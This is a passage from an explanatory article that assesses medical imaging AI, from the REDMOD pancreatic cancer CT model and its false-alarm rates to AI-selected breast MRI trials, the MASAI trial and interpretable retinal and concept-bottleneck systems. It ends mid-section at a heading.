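The AUC on the test scans was 0.82. Flora reports in *REDMOD Flagged Pancreatic Cancer an Average of 16 Months Before Diagnosis* that REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 people who later had cancer, a sensitivity of 73%. It also flagged 81 of the 430 who did not, so its specificity was about 81%. With only 63 cancers, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 61% to 82%. The median time from scan to diagnosis was 475 days, or nearly 16 months. That figure depends heavily on which old scans the researchers collected, although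 news reports present it as how early the model detects cancer.

### The comparison with radiologists

Two abdominal radiologists, each with three years' experience after training, read the same scans without knowing the outcomes. They flagged 38.9% of the cancers on average. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, they flagged 23% and REDMOD flagged 68%. Only about 16 test patients had scans that early, if the test set had the same mix of scan dates relative to diagnosis as the whole collection. GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports that the researchers warned about the small numbers.

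The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* gives their average specificity as 92.2%, against 81.1% for REDMOD. If REDMOD's scores follow bell curves of equal width for scans with and without cancer, a cut-off strict enough to match the radiologists' specificity would catch roughly 45% to 53% of the cancers, reducing its lead from 34 points to between 6 and 14. A radiologist's flag was also slightly stronger evidence of cancer, because it multiplied the odds by 5 (38.9 ÷ 7.8), while REDMOD's multiplied them by 3.9 (73.0 ÷ 18.9).

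People could therefore perceive some of the signal. Other radiologists had read all these scans as normal, but the two readers flagged the cancer patients five times as often as the controls. They may have done better because they were focusing on the pancreas and expected some of the patients to have cancer. Two readers are too few to represent radiologists in general. Khan, Belhaj and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* that a benchmark called PANORAMA compared tumour-detection software with 68 radiologists from 12 countries.

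### What a later diagnosis can establish

Retrospective validation means testing a model on old records whose outcomes are already known. It suits a signal that nobody can see, because the label comes from what happened after the scan and no radiologist has to agree that the pancreas looked abnormal. If scores computed from the scans alone are higher in people who later develop cancer, something in the scans predicted it, though not necessarily the cancer itself.

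One possible source of error is the choice of controls. Despite the matching, the cancer patients were 69 years old on average and the controls 64. The pancreas changes with age, and if ages within each group typically varied by ten years, a model that recognised only age would have an AUC of about 0.64. That is well below 0.82, but age could still account for part of the model's performance. The two groups may also have had scans for different reasons. A patient whose undiagnosed cancer already causes stomach pain may go to a different department from one with a kidney stone, and the staff there may use different scanner settings.

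Texture measures are sensitive to scan settings. Khan and colleagues list the thickness of the image slices, the size of the image elements and the method that reconstructs the picture from the raw data. REDMOD could therefore have learned to recognise where a scan came from, as the pneumonia classifier did. When the researchers tested it on people without cancer, it left unflagged 81% of 539 people from several hospitals and 87.5% of 80 from a public collection. Unfamiliar scanners evidently did not sharply increase false alarms. But these tests measured only specificity, and the sensitivity of 73% comes from just 63 patients in the study's own collection.

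When patients had a second scan months after the first, REDMOD classified both scans the same way in 90% to 92% of cases. Random flagging at the same rates would produce agreement of about 61% to 69%, so the model is responding to something stable. A model that detected a patient's age or build would be just as consistent, although BMJ Group presents the agreement as a sign that the changes reliably indicate later disease.

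Other illnesses are harder to rule out as the source of the signal. Diabetes and chronic inflammation of the pancreas are both associated with a higher risk of pancreatic cancer, and both can alter the pancreas. A model that detected these conditions would do well against controls drawn from ordinary patients. It would do much worse among people with newly diagnosed diabetes, because those without cancer would have diabetes too. The Mayo team intends REDMOD mainly for that group, so a convincing test needs controls from it. The team is investigating whether the signal comes from the part of the pancreas where the tumour later grows. If it does, a general illness is a less likely explanation.

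Earlier Mayo models reached AUCs of 0.98 and 0.91 on scans taken before diagnosis. REDMOD's test used more controls per cancer to come closer to real conditions, but that ratio does not by itself change an AUC. REDMOD's lower AUC must reflect different patients, different controls or a different method, and it is the more cautious figure to use for planning.

### What a flag means among 100,000 people

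About one in eight people in REDMOD's test set later had cancer, and 46 of the model's 127 flags (36%) were correct. Cancer is much rarer among the people a clinic would test, so a much smaller share of its flags would be correct there.

Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Confirming the Link Between New-Onset Diabetes and Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) describes a study of 2,122 people aged 50 or over with newly diagnosed diabetes. Within three years, 18 of them had pancreatic cancer, eight times the rate expected in similar people without diabetes. The expected rate was therefore about 0.1%. Among 100,000 people with that risk, 100 would develop the disease within three years, and REDMOD would flag 73 of them. It would also flag 18.9% of the other 99,900, or 18,881 people, so only one in 260 flagged people would have cancer.

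A newer study of 18,838 adults with newly diagnosed diabetes found a three-year rate of 0.62%. Other information about a patient can identify a smaller group at higher risk. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026) gives the example of patients with a starting risk of 3%.

| Group of 100,000 | Cancers within three years | Flagged, with cancer | Flagged, without cancer | Positive predictive value |
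|---|---|---|---|---|
| People over 50 without diabetes | 100 | 73 | 18,881 | 0.4% |
| Newly diagnosed diabetes | 620 | 453 | 18,783 | 2.4% |
| Starting risk of 3% | 3,000 | 2,190 | 18,333 | 10.7% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from one group to the next, so a flag is more likely to be correct in a group with more cancers. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer suggests that a flag could raise a patient's estimated risk from 3% to between 12% and 15%, a little more than the study's figures support. In that group, REDMOD would miss 810 cancers, leaving an unflagged patient with a risk of about 1%. That is higher than the average for people with newly diagnosed diabetes, so a clear result would not be a reason to stop monitoring the patient.

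All these figures assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in each group. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, told GI & Hepatology News that nobody has yet tested REDMOD at the prevalence expected in clinical use.

### Acting on a flag

When the model flags a scan that looks normal, a radiologist cannot confirm or rule out cancer by looking at the scan again. Goenka points out that breast and lung screening have well-defined steps for resolving borderline findings, and that doctors have no such steps for a pancreas that is flagged but looks normal. The options he names include closer surveillance, molecular imaging and endoscopic ultrasound.

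In endoscopic ultrasound, a doctor passes a thin tube with an ultrasound probe down the throat to a point next to the pancreas. *Combining multimodal medical imaging and artificial intelligence for the early diagnosis* reports that the procedure can detect tumours as small as 5 mm, and that it is more sensitive than CT or MRI for tumours up to 2 cm. It could therefore show the doctor a tumour that the model flagged but that no one could see on the CT scan. But the model may flag a patient before a tumour reaches 5 mm, and then the doctor does not know where to take a tissue sample. A clean sample from the wrong place would do little to rule out cancer, and the needle can cause bleeding or inflammation. Even in the group with a 3% starting risk, nearly nine in ten flagged people would undergo the procedure without having cancer.

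A repeat CT scan is easier to arrange and may show that a lump has appeared, but it exposes the patient to more radiation and months of worry. Running REDMOD on the new scan would add little information, because its output seldom changes between scans, so a mistaken flag is likely to recur.

Waiting for symptoms spares healthy people these tests but wastes the early warning. Even a yearly check could be too slow, since 40% of the study's cancer patients were diagnosed within a year of the scan. Removing part of the pancreas because of a flag alone would put many people without cancer through major surgery.

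The flag may be most useful for patients whom doctors are already investigating. British guidelines recommend urgent abdominal imaging for people with new diabetes and unexplained weight loss, and the scans often look normal. Doctors have to decide what to do next for these patients anyway, and even a fourfold change in the odds could help them choose who has an ultrasound first. A second test would help more if its mistakes were different from REDMOD's. Tatjana Crnogorac-Jurcevic, a cancer researcher who was not involved in the study, told Live Science that she would like to combine REDMOD with the urine tests her group is developing. If such a test wrongly flagged one healthy person in ten, independently of REDMOD, requiring both tests to be positive would cut the 18,333 false alarms to about 1,833, but it would also miss any cancers that the second test missed.

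### Signals that doctors can check another way

PANDA, another model for pancreatic cancer, produces far fewer false alarms, but it is designed to detect tumours that are already there. It works on CT scans taken without contrast, the injected dye that makes tumours easier to see. It was trained on 3,208 patients and tested on 6,239 from ten centres, detecting abnormal growths with an AUC of 0.986 to 0.996. It also beat the average radiologist by 34.1% in sensitivity and 6.3% in specificity. That comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, because doctors who suspect pancreatic cancer normally order a scan with contrast.

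In a retrospective test on 20,530 consecutive hospital patients, PANDA's specificity was 99.9%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 100 of 100,000 healthy people, compared with almost 19,000 for REDMOD. Doctors can also check a PANDA flag promptly by ordering a scan with contrast, on which they can often see the tumour, but they have no such scan for REDMOD's signal.

Doctors can name some of the changes that precede pancreatic cancer. OncLive's *Body Composition Changes on CT Scans May Help Identify Pancreatic Cancer Risk* (2026) describes a study of 1,825 patients and 3,650 matched controls at Mayo sites in three states. Software measured muscle, the fat under the skin and the fat around the organs on successive scans. The patients lost both kinds of fat faster than the controls during the three years before diagnosis, while differences in muscle were clearest in the last 12 months.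 These changes separated future patients from controls only moderately well.

Researchers at Dana-Farber, a cancer centre in Boston, had earlier found the opposite order, with muscle loss detectable up to 18 months before diagnosis and fat loss only about six months before. One of them, Brian Wolpin, doubted that doctors could use the finding on its own. But doctors can at least check it by comparing the software's measurements with the scan and the patient's recorded weight.

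ENDPAC, a simple risk score for people with new diabetes, already uses weight loss, along with age and blood sugar. Its AUC was 0.87 in the patients used to develop it, though that figure is not directly comparable with REDMOD's 0.82 in different people. REDMOD measures only the pancreas, but the gland may change as the body loses fat, so part of REDMOD's signal could reflect weight loss. Researchers could check this by testing whether REDMOD still predicts cancer among patients with the same ENDPAC score. If it did not, ENDPAC's simpler measurements would work as well.

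### Stage, survival and the first trial

Khan and colleagues found no study showing that AI had helped doctors catch pancreatic cancers at an earlier stage, perform more operations that could cure them, or extend survival. A scan that looks normal does not establish a cancer's stage. Many of the cancers diagnosed within a year of the scan had probably already invaded surrounding tissue, although REDMOD's developers describe the disease it detects as "stage 0", meaning that it has not yet done so. In the study of 18,838 people with new diabetes, 65% of the cancers were at stage IV when doctors diagnosed them, on average eight months after the diabetes. A scan taken when the diabetes appeared would therefore give about half as much warning as in REDMOD's test.

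Earlier detection may help patients live longer. *Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* cites a median survival of 9.8 years for high-risk people whose cancers doctors found through surveillance, compared with 1.5 years for other patients. Part of that difference may be illusory, because a flag that brings a diagnosis forward by 16 months adds 16 months to a patient's recorded survival even if she dies on the same date. This alone cannot explain a gap of eight years, but surveillance also tends to find slow-growing tumours, and the people under surveillance may differ from other patients. A randomised trial could avoid these problems by counting deaths among everyone assigned to each group.

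The Mayo team is now running AI-PACED, a prospective study that follows patients forward from the scan. Clinical Trials Finder's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer* lists it as recruiting, with a start date of 24 March 2026 and a planned 100 participants. According to the National Cancer Institute, participants must have new diabetes and an ENDPAC score of at least 3. They have repeated CT scans with AI analysis and give blood for later research. Mayo Clinic's *AI-Augmented Imaging For Early Detection Of Pancreatic Cancer* says the study aims to test whether this screening is feasible and whether it finds cancer earlier than waiting for symptoms. As of June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved REDMOD for use in patients.

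AI-PACED is too small to measure an effect on survival. If the participants' risk is 3%, about three of them will develop cancer within three years. At the rates in the Gut study, REDMOD would flag two of those three and 18 people without cancer in a single round of scans. AI-PACED could still provide evidence about those 18, including how many further tests they have and whether any cause harm.

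A much larger study, the Early Detection Initiative, tests the step before REDMOD, which is choosing whom to scan. Veeva's *early detection initiative for pancreatic cancer* lists 8,869 participants in two groups, with non-randomised allocation. Doctors calculate ENDPAC scores in one group and scan the people who score above zero, while researchers follow the other group only through medical records. At a three-year cancer rate of 0.62%, the two groups together would have only about 55 cancers. The scans could still give REDMOD a fairer test than the Mayo archive did, because the people without cancer would also have new diabetes.

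## An MRI trial of women flagged after clear mammograms

Doctors who receive a flag from REDMOD have no reliable way to check whether a normal-looking pancreas contains cancer. They do have a reliable way to check a breast, because magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can show tumours that do not stand out on a mammogram, the X-ray image used in screening. ScreenTrustMRI, a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, enrolled women whose mammograms radiologists had read as clear but software had scored as high-risk. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported the interim results, and the final results followed in November 2026.

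Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every two years. At Karolinska, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss whether to call the woman back. Around 30% of breast cancers in screened women are interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due.

### How the software chose the women

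The software, AISmartDensity, combines scores from three kinds of neural network. The first estimates risk, and the researchers trained it on mammograms of women without cancer to pick out those who would develop it within five years. The second estimates masking, or how easily a tumour could be hidden in the breast, and they trained it on radiologists' judgements of how hard normal mammograms were to read. The third looks for signs of existing cancer. The software puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them and adjusts for age, so a mammogram with few signs of cancer can still exceed the cut-off if the other two scores are high.

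Strand's 2026 report to the Swedish Breast Cancer Association, *Forskningsrapport*, describes an earlier test on archived mammograms. The 8% of women with the highest AISmartDensity scores had 152 of the 455 cancers (33%) that doctors diagnosed within three years of a clear mammogram. Breast density is the conventional basis for choosing women for extra scans, and the 8% who ranked highest on the best measure of it had 57. The AUC was 0.72 for AISmartDensity and 0.61 for density. AISmartDensity could therefore identify a group with more hidden cancers than usual, but most women in that group would not have one.

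In the trial, the software scored 59,354 mammograms and flagged 4,103 women, or 6.9%. Of the 3,821 women invited, 1,315 agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 of them to have an MRI scan and 652 to continue with ordinary screening. In the MRI group, 559 women had the scan, 90 did not attend, and 14 could not have one for medical reasons.

### Checking a prediction with a second instrument

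A mammogram records how much of the X-ray beam the tissue absorbs, so a tumour can blend into dense tissue that absorbs about as much. The MRI scans used an injected contrast agent, which tends to make invasive tumours stand out from the tissue around them. A radiologist can therefore see a tumour on the MRI scan without knowing what the software detected in the mammogram. Unlike a REDMOD flag, the scan also shows the doctor where to take a tissue sample, which is then tested to establish whether the tissue is cancerous.

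Radiologists saw findings that needed further investigation in 95 of the 559 women. Doctors took tissue samples from 71 of them and found cancer in 36, a rate of 64.4 per 1,000 MRI examinations (uncertainty range 46.8 to 88.1). Doctors could not sample the findings in the other 24 women, so those women were due for repeat scans.

A tumour on the scan confirms that radiologists missed a cancer on the woman's mammogram. A clear scan does not prove the software wrong, because one of its three parts predicts cancer up to five years ahead and the tumour may not exist yet. The team read the scans knowing that the software had flagged every woman, which may have made them more suspicious. Testing tissue samples protects against mistaking harmless lumps for cancer, but more suspicious readers would still order more samples.

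MRI cannot show which features of the mammogram the software used, or whether people could have seen them. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mammograms showed subtle suspicious signs in hindsight, and they planned to have radiologists read them again. Radiologists may also recognise much of what the masking network detects, since it was trained on their judgements. The risk network is the most likely to use imperceptible features because its training images came from women without current cancer. In 16 of the 36 women with cancer, the risk or masking score was higher than the score for signs of cancer, so the result did not come only from small tumours that the readers overlooked.

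The software could still be relying on a shortcut, because most of the training images came from Karolinska and all the trial's mammograms came from machines made by one manufacturer, Hologic. The team that developed the software also ran the trial, and two of its members own shares in ClearScanAI. An independent trial at a hospital with another manufacturer's machines would test both the signal and the developers' explanation of it.

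### Comparing the software with breast density

Salim and colleagues compared their result with DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. DENSE found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 MRI examinations, or about one in every 60, compared with about one in every 15 among the women AISmartDensity had flagged at Karolinska.

| Women who had MRI after a clear mammogram | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
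|---|---|
| Flagged by AISmartDensity | 64.4 |
| Extremely dense breasts (DENSE) | 16.5 |
| Dense breasts (another study, two types of scan) | 31 and 33 |
| Average risk (another study) | 22.6 |

These figures come from different countries, age groups and screening programmes, so the ratios between them are unreliable. They would imply, for example, that choosing women with extremely dense breasts is worse than choosing women at average risk. The archived mammograms allow a fairer comparison because the researchers applied both methods to the same women. In that comparison, AISmartDensity still picked out 2.7 times as many future cancers as density did.

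The software also chose mostly different women than selection by breast density would have, since only 17% of those it flagged had extremely dense breasts. Among the 36 women with cancer, MRI showed extremely dense tissue in five and only scattered dense tissue in 18, so selecting by density alone would have missed most of them.

The higher yield lowers the cost of finding each cancer. If an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram, as the researchers assumed, finding one cancer at Karolinska cost about as much as 155 mammograms. At the yield in DENSE, it would cost about as much as 600. Ordinary Swedish screening finds about one cancer per 200 mammograms.

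### What random assignment adds

The MRI results show that many flagged women had cancer, but not that finding it early helped them. For some, the next mammogram would have found the same tumour while it was still small. To measure the scan's effect, the researchers needed to compare the women who had it with similar women who did not. All the women in the trial had been flagged by the software and had agreed to take part, and they were randomly assigned to be scanned or not.

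The researchers followed both groups for 27 months and counted "early detection failures", defined as interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm, and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 26.1 failures per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. Interval cancers accounted for most of the difference, with 19.4 fewer per 1,000 women in the MRI group. The corresponding reduction in the DENSE trial was 4.1 per 1,000.

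The rates correspond to about 17 women in one group and three in the other. With so few cases, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 95%, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The figure for the MRI group seems to leave out at least some tumours the extra scan revealed. Three of the cancers in the interim report had already spread to the lymph nodes, and about a quarter of the tumours surgeons removed measured 17 mm or more. Counting all of those would give more than three failures. The trial is therefore good evidence that scanned women were less likely to have a cancer surface later, but weaker evidence that the scan caught cancers before they had grown or spread.

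The measured benefit also depends on whether researchers count everyone they assigned to MRI or only those who had the scan. In DENSE, interval cancers were 50% less common among women invited to MRI than among those not invited, but over 80% less common among women who had the scan. The second figure is closer to the effect of the scan itself, but it can mislead because women who attend may differ from those who don't. A health service deciding whether to offer MRI needs the first figure. The two figures should be closer at Karolinska, because women agreed to take part before the random assignment and 84% of the MRI group had the scan.

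The randomized trial tested the benefit of MRI for flagged women, but it did not compare the software with another way of choosing them. MRI might also have reduced interval cancers in women chosen at random, though probably by less. To compare two selection methods directly, researchers would have to randomly assign women to one or the other and give each group the same number of scans.

The women without MRI provided a separate check on the flag. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that the rate of early detection failures was just under 3 per 1,000 among women whom the software classed as low-risk. The rate was about nine times as high among flagged women who also had only ordinary screening. Part of that gap may reflect who volunteered, because women who worry about a family history of cancer may be more willing to join a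 trial. The gap is still better evidence than the MRI scans alone that the flag contains real information, because the researchers did not scan any unflagged women for comparison.

### Cancers that might never have caused harm

Some of the cancers that MRI finds would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding them is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to surgery and other treatment they did not need. A tissue sample can confirm that a growth is cancer, but it cannot show whether the cancer would have caused symptoms without treatment.

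The trial's figures show why overdiagnosis is a concern. For every 1,000 women assigned to MRI, the scans revealed about 54 cancers, but the MRI group had only about 21 fewer early detection failures. The other 33 would include cancers that the next mammogram would have found while they were still small, cancers that would have surfaced after 27 months, and overdiagnosed cancers that would never have surfaced. Telling these apart will take much longer follow-up. If the total number of cancers in the group without MRI catches up, there was little overdiagnosis. Otherwise, the remaining gap is an estimate of how much there was.

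Salim and colleagues made a more optimistic calculation. The 559 scanned women represent the top 6.9% of about 8,100, among whom 57 cancers would be expected by the end of the next round of ordinary screening. The 36 cancers that MRI found would be 63% of those, but this assumes that all 36 would have been among the 57. In the archived mammograms, the women with the top 8% of scores had only 33% of the later cancers, which would be about 19 of the 57. Unless the women who volunteered were at unusually high risk, many of the cancers that MRI found would not have come to light by the end of the next round.

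The evidence from the tumours is mixed. Of the 35 surgically removed, 30 were at least partly invasive, and invasive cancers are more likely to cause harm than those still confined to the milk ducts. But only five were of the highest grade, which look the most abnormal and usually grow the fastest. Fredrik Strand, who led the trial, said in AuntMinnie's *AI increases breast MRI's cancer detection 4-fold* that he expected it was "valuable to find these cancers now" rather than two years later or when they caused symptoms.

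AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes another study, in which MRI found more early cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones. Overdiagnosis would produce that pattern, although a study with few advanced cancers could also miss a real reduction. Nobody yet knows whether MRI at Karolinska reduced deaths from breast cancer, and Gudmundsson reports that the researchers want longer follow-up to find out.

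The first scan also tends to find more cancers than later ones, because it picks up tumours that have accumulated over several years. A programme that repeated MRI every two years would probably find fewer than 64 cancers per 1,000 examinations after the first round.

### Women below the cut-off

Under this design, most women with a missed cancer may still go without MRI, because the software leaves far more women unflagged than it flags. According to Gudmundsson, the final analysis covered 59,810 women with clear mammograms, and the software flagged 4,555 of them, or 7.6%. If the other 55,255 all counted as low-risk, their rate of just under 3 early detection failures per 1,000 women would mean about 160 failures. The flagged women, at 26 per 1,000, would have about 119 without MRI.

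If every flagged woman had MRI and it worked as well as in the trial, the programme would prevent about 97 of the 279 failures, or 35%. The actual share would be lower because many women would decline. Lowering the cut-off would find more of the missed cancers, but each extra group of scans would find fewer than the last.

Doctors would find missed cancers in women who scored below the cut-off only when the cancers caused symptoms or showed up on the next mammogram. These women were no worse off than under ordinary screening, since they kept their usual appointments and two radiologists had read their mammograms. They could become worse off if a screening programme treated a low score as reassurance and invited them less often. Before doing that, the programme could give MRI to a random sample of women with low scores to measure how many cancers the software misses.

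### The American trial of Mirai

A trial in the United States uses another risk model, Mirai, in much the same way. Mirai, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicts a woman's chance of breast cancer from her mammogram. UCSF's *Mirai-MRI*, registered as NCT07121972, describes a plan to scan 400 women aged 40 to 89 whose mammograms were clear but whose Mirai scores for two-year risk were in the top 3%. Sites in San Francisco and Worcester, Massachusetts, are accepting patients, but those in San Diego and Chicago have not opened yet.

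All the participants will have MRI, so the trial's main result will be the number of cancers per 1,000 examinations. 400 scans would find about 26 cancers if Mirai does as well as AISmartDensity did, and nine at the rate in the study of average-risk women. But women may have the scan up to 12 months after screening, compared with three months for most women at Karolinska, so some of the tumours found may have developed after the mammogram.

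The researchers will also compare women by their scores on Tyrer-Cuzick, a standard risk model that uses information such as family history. If MRI finds many cancers in women with a high Mirai score but a low Tyrer-Cuzick score, the mammogram must contain information that the standard model lacks. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial records, lists a separate trial that gives MRI to women flagged by Mirai and to women flagged only by Tyrer-Cuzick. Unlike the Karolinska trial, it can check some women whom Mirai did not flag.

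Mirai may have less to add than AISmartDensity. AuntMinnie's *AI model predicts 10-year breast cancer risk* gives Mirai's AUC as 0.63 or 0.64 in three groups of women. In one of those groups, the 10% of women with the highest Mirai scores had 24% of the cancers, almost the same as the 23% among the 10% with the highest Tyrer-Cuzick scores. Mirai may do better over the two years that matter in the new trial, since a tumour that is already growing is more likely to have left traces on the mammogram.

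The National Cancer Institute lists a further aim of comparing interval cancers in the scanned women with those in earlier high-risk patients and in current high-risk patients who did not have MRI. Without random assignment, a difference could come from changes in screening over time or from differences between women who accept a scan and those who do not. The trial could show that Mirai's flags are often right, but it will provide much weaker evidence than ScreenTrustMRI about whether women benefit when doctors act on them.

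### MASAI and the test of a whole workflow

MASAI, another Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas on the images. In an early analysis, the AI group required 44% fewer readings.

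ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the results after two years:

| Result | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

ecancer describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. With counts of 82 and 93, however, the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The result is reassuring about a system that needs far fewer readings, since a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely, but it does not establish that AI support reduces them. Overdiagnosis is a question here too, because screening with AI support found 76 more cancers while interval cancers fell by only 11. Later screening rounds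 will show how many of the extra cancers ordinary reading would have found anyway.

MASAI cannot show why radiologists found more cancers. The marks on the images may have helped them, they may have looked harder at mammograms with high scores, or they may have benefited from having fewer mammograms to read. The totals could be the same whether the software's score was excellent and the marks useless, or the reverse. To separate these effects, researchers would have to show some radiologists only the score and others only the marks.

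Radiologists also still decided which women to call back, so a pattern that only the software could detect might lead to a second reading of the mammogram but not, by itself, to more tests. At Karolinska, the software's score alone determined which women with clear mammograms were eligible for MRI, so such a pattern could lead to more tests.

MASAI tested the whole screening process, which is the right test for a hospital that plans to copy all of it. The evidence is less relevant if the hospital uses different software, different mammography machines or radiologists with a different level of experience. MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Kristina Lång, the trial's lead researcher, recommends continuous monitoring wherever hospitals introduce AI, because its effects may vary between screening programmes and over time.

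## Eye-scan systems restricted to findings a doctor can check

An MRI scan can confirm a software warning about a mammogram even if nobody knows what the software detected. Another approach is to have a model report findings that a doctor can see and then decide from those findings alone, which keeps hidden features out of the decision. Two of the best-tested systems of this kind look for disease in images of the retina.

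### A tissue map between scan and decision

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that the AI company DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital. It works on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use near-infrared light to image the retina in three dimensions. Doctors use these scans to decide whether a patient needs an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or only observation.

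One network turns the scan into a map that labels each point as one of 15 types, covering healthy layers, signs of disease and image artefacts. It was trained on 877 scans, with tissues outlined by hand on about three of every 128 slices. A second network, trained on the maps of 14,884 scans, recommends a referral using only the map. A doctor who doubts a recommendation can compare the map with the scan to check, for instance, whether fluid marked on the map is really there.

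The researchers tested the system on 997 other patients and used their later records to determine the correct recommendations. With only the scan, the system was wrong for 5.5% of patients, and the two best retina specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. The other six experts did significantly worse than the system. Five of the eight experts came close to its accuracy when they also had a retinal photograph and the patient's notes. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed urgent care.

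The researchers also trained a network to go straight from the scan to the recommendation. Its error rate was 5.5% too, so using the map did not measurably reduce accuracy, although a test of this size could miss a difference of about a percentage point.

The map also made the system easier to repair. On scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The system's five copies of the mapping network produced maps of these scans that differed greatly and showed extra retinal layers, so a doctor could have seen the problem before anyone counted the errors. The researchers retrained the mapping network on 152 hand-labelled scans from the new machine and did not change the referral network. The error rate then fell to 3.4%, or four errors in 116 patients. To adapt a network that goes directly from scan to referral, they would probably have needed many new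 scans with confirmed referral decisions.

A doctor can check the map but not easily how the referral network uses it. The map records the thickness of the retina's layers, and women's maculas are thinner on average than men's, so the map may well encode the patient's sex. A network restricted to visible findings can still combine them in ways that no doctor would notice. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that a map with one label per point may leave out information that other diagnoses require. They give some uses of radiomics, the approach behind REDMOD, as an example.

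### Separate detectors for known lesions

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. A system called IDx-DR has separate detectors for the known signs of the disease, including tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single yes-or-no result on whether the patient has more than mild disease.

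*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR in a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care practices. Staff with four hours' training took the photographs for the software. Specialists in Wisconsin established the ground truth by grading wider, three-dimensional photographs taken by professionals. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild diabetic eye disease, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them. After a statistical adjustment, the official sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity was 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. A nearly identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in an earlier laboratory test, but the graders in that test had only the same flat photographs as the software and could miss the same swelling.

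The US Food and Drug Administration then authorised IDx-DR as the first AI system in medicine to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. Nobody at the practice has to check the lesions, so the restriction mainly helps the developers and regulators who assess the system, and the eye specialist who sees the patient next and can look for the damage directly. Among the 500 participants whom the researchers had not selected for high blood sugar, 97 had more than mild disease. At that rate, about 69% of the people IDx-DR flags would have it. The equivalent figure for REDMOD would be 11%, even in a high-risk group.

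The developers argue that detectors for known lesions are safer because doctors have more than a century of experience with these signs and because the signs are the same in every racial and ethnic group. They also expect overlapping detectors to be less affected by small changes in an image. The trial found no significant effect of race or sex on accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 people were Asian. The researchers did not compare IDx-DR with an unrestricted network.

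A detector can also work better in some people than in others even when the sign it looks for is the same in everyone. IDx-DR raised more false alarms in people under 65, and the developers suspect the cause is a shiny membrane, common in younger eyes, that looks like fatty deposits. They could offer this specific explanation because they knew what each detector was meant to find.

Because the system is restricted to signs of diabetic damage, it can miss other diseases. It did not flag six of the 11 people with an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. The trial was not designed to measure this, but a patient could take a clear result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

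### Correcting a finding

Some restricted models also let a doctor change a finding and see how the prediction changes. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method for building them. One part of the model, *g*, estimates a list of named concepts *c* from the image *x*. Another part, *f*, makes the prediction from those concepts alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

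Koh's team used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the study that also supplied the X-rays for the pain and beer networks. The model estimated ten findings, such as bony spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used them to predict the radiologist's arthritis grade, on a scale shortened to run from 0 to 3. Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is

*grade = 0.2 + 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs*.

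If the model scores both findings as 2, the predicted grade is 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 2.0. If a radiologist then notices that the supposed spur is an artefact and changes its score to 0, the prediction falls to 1.2. She can make this correction without knowing how the model interprets pixels.

In the experiment, *f* was a small neural network, and the researchers simulated the doctor by substituting the values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting just two findings reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Radiologists base the grade on these same findings, so the recorded values were bound to predict the recorded grade well. A doctor in a clinic might improve the prediction less.

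The restriction did not reduce accuracy in the knee test, where the typical error was 0.418 for the better bottleneck models and 0.441 for a standard network. In a test with 200 bird species and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of photographs and the standard network misidentified 17.5%.

Restriction can also partly protect against shortcuts. The researchers pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the photographs, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Many species share a wing colour, so a background predicts wing colour less reliably than it predicts species.

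### Extra information in a concept's score

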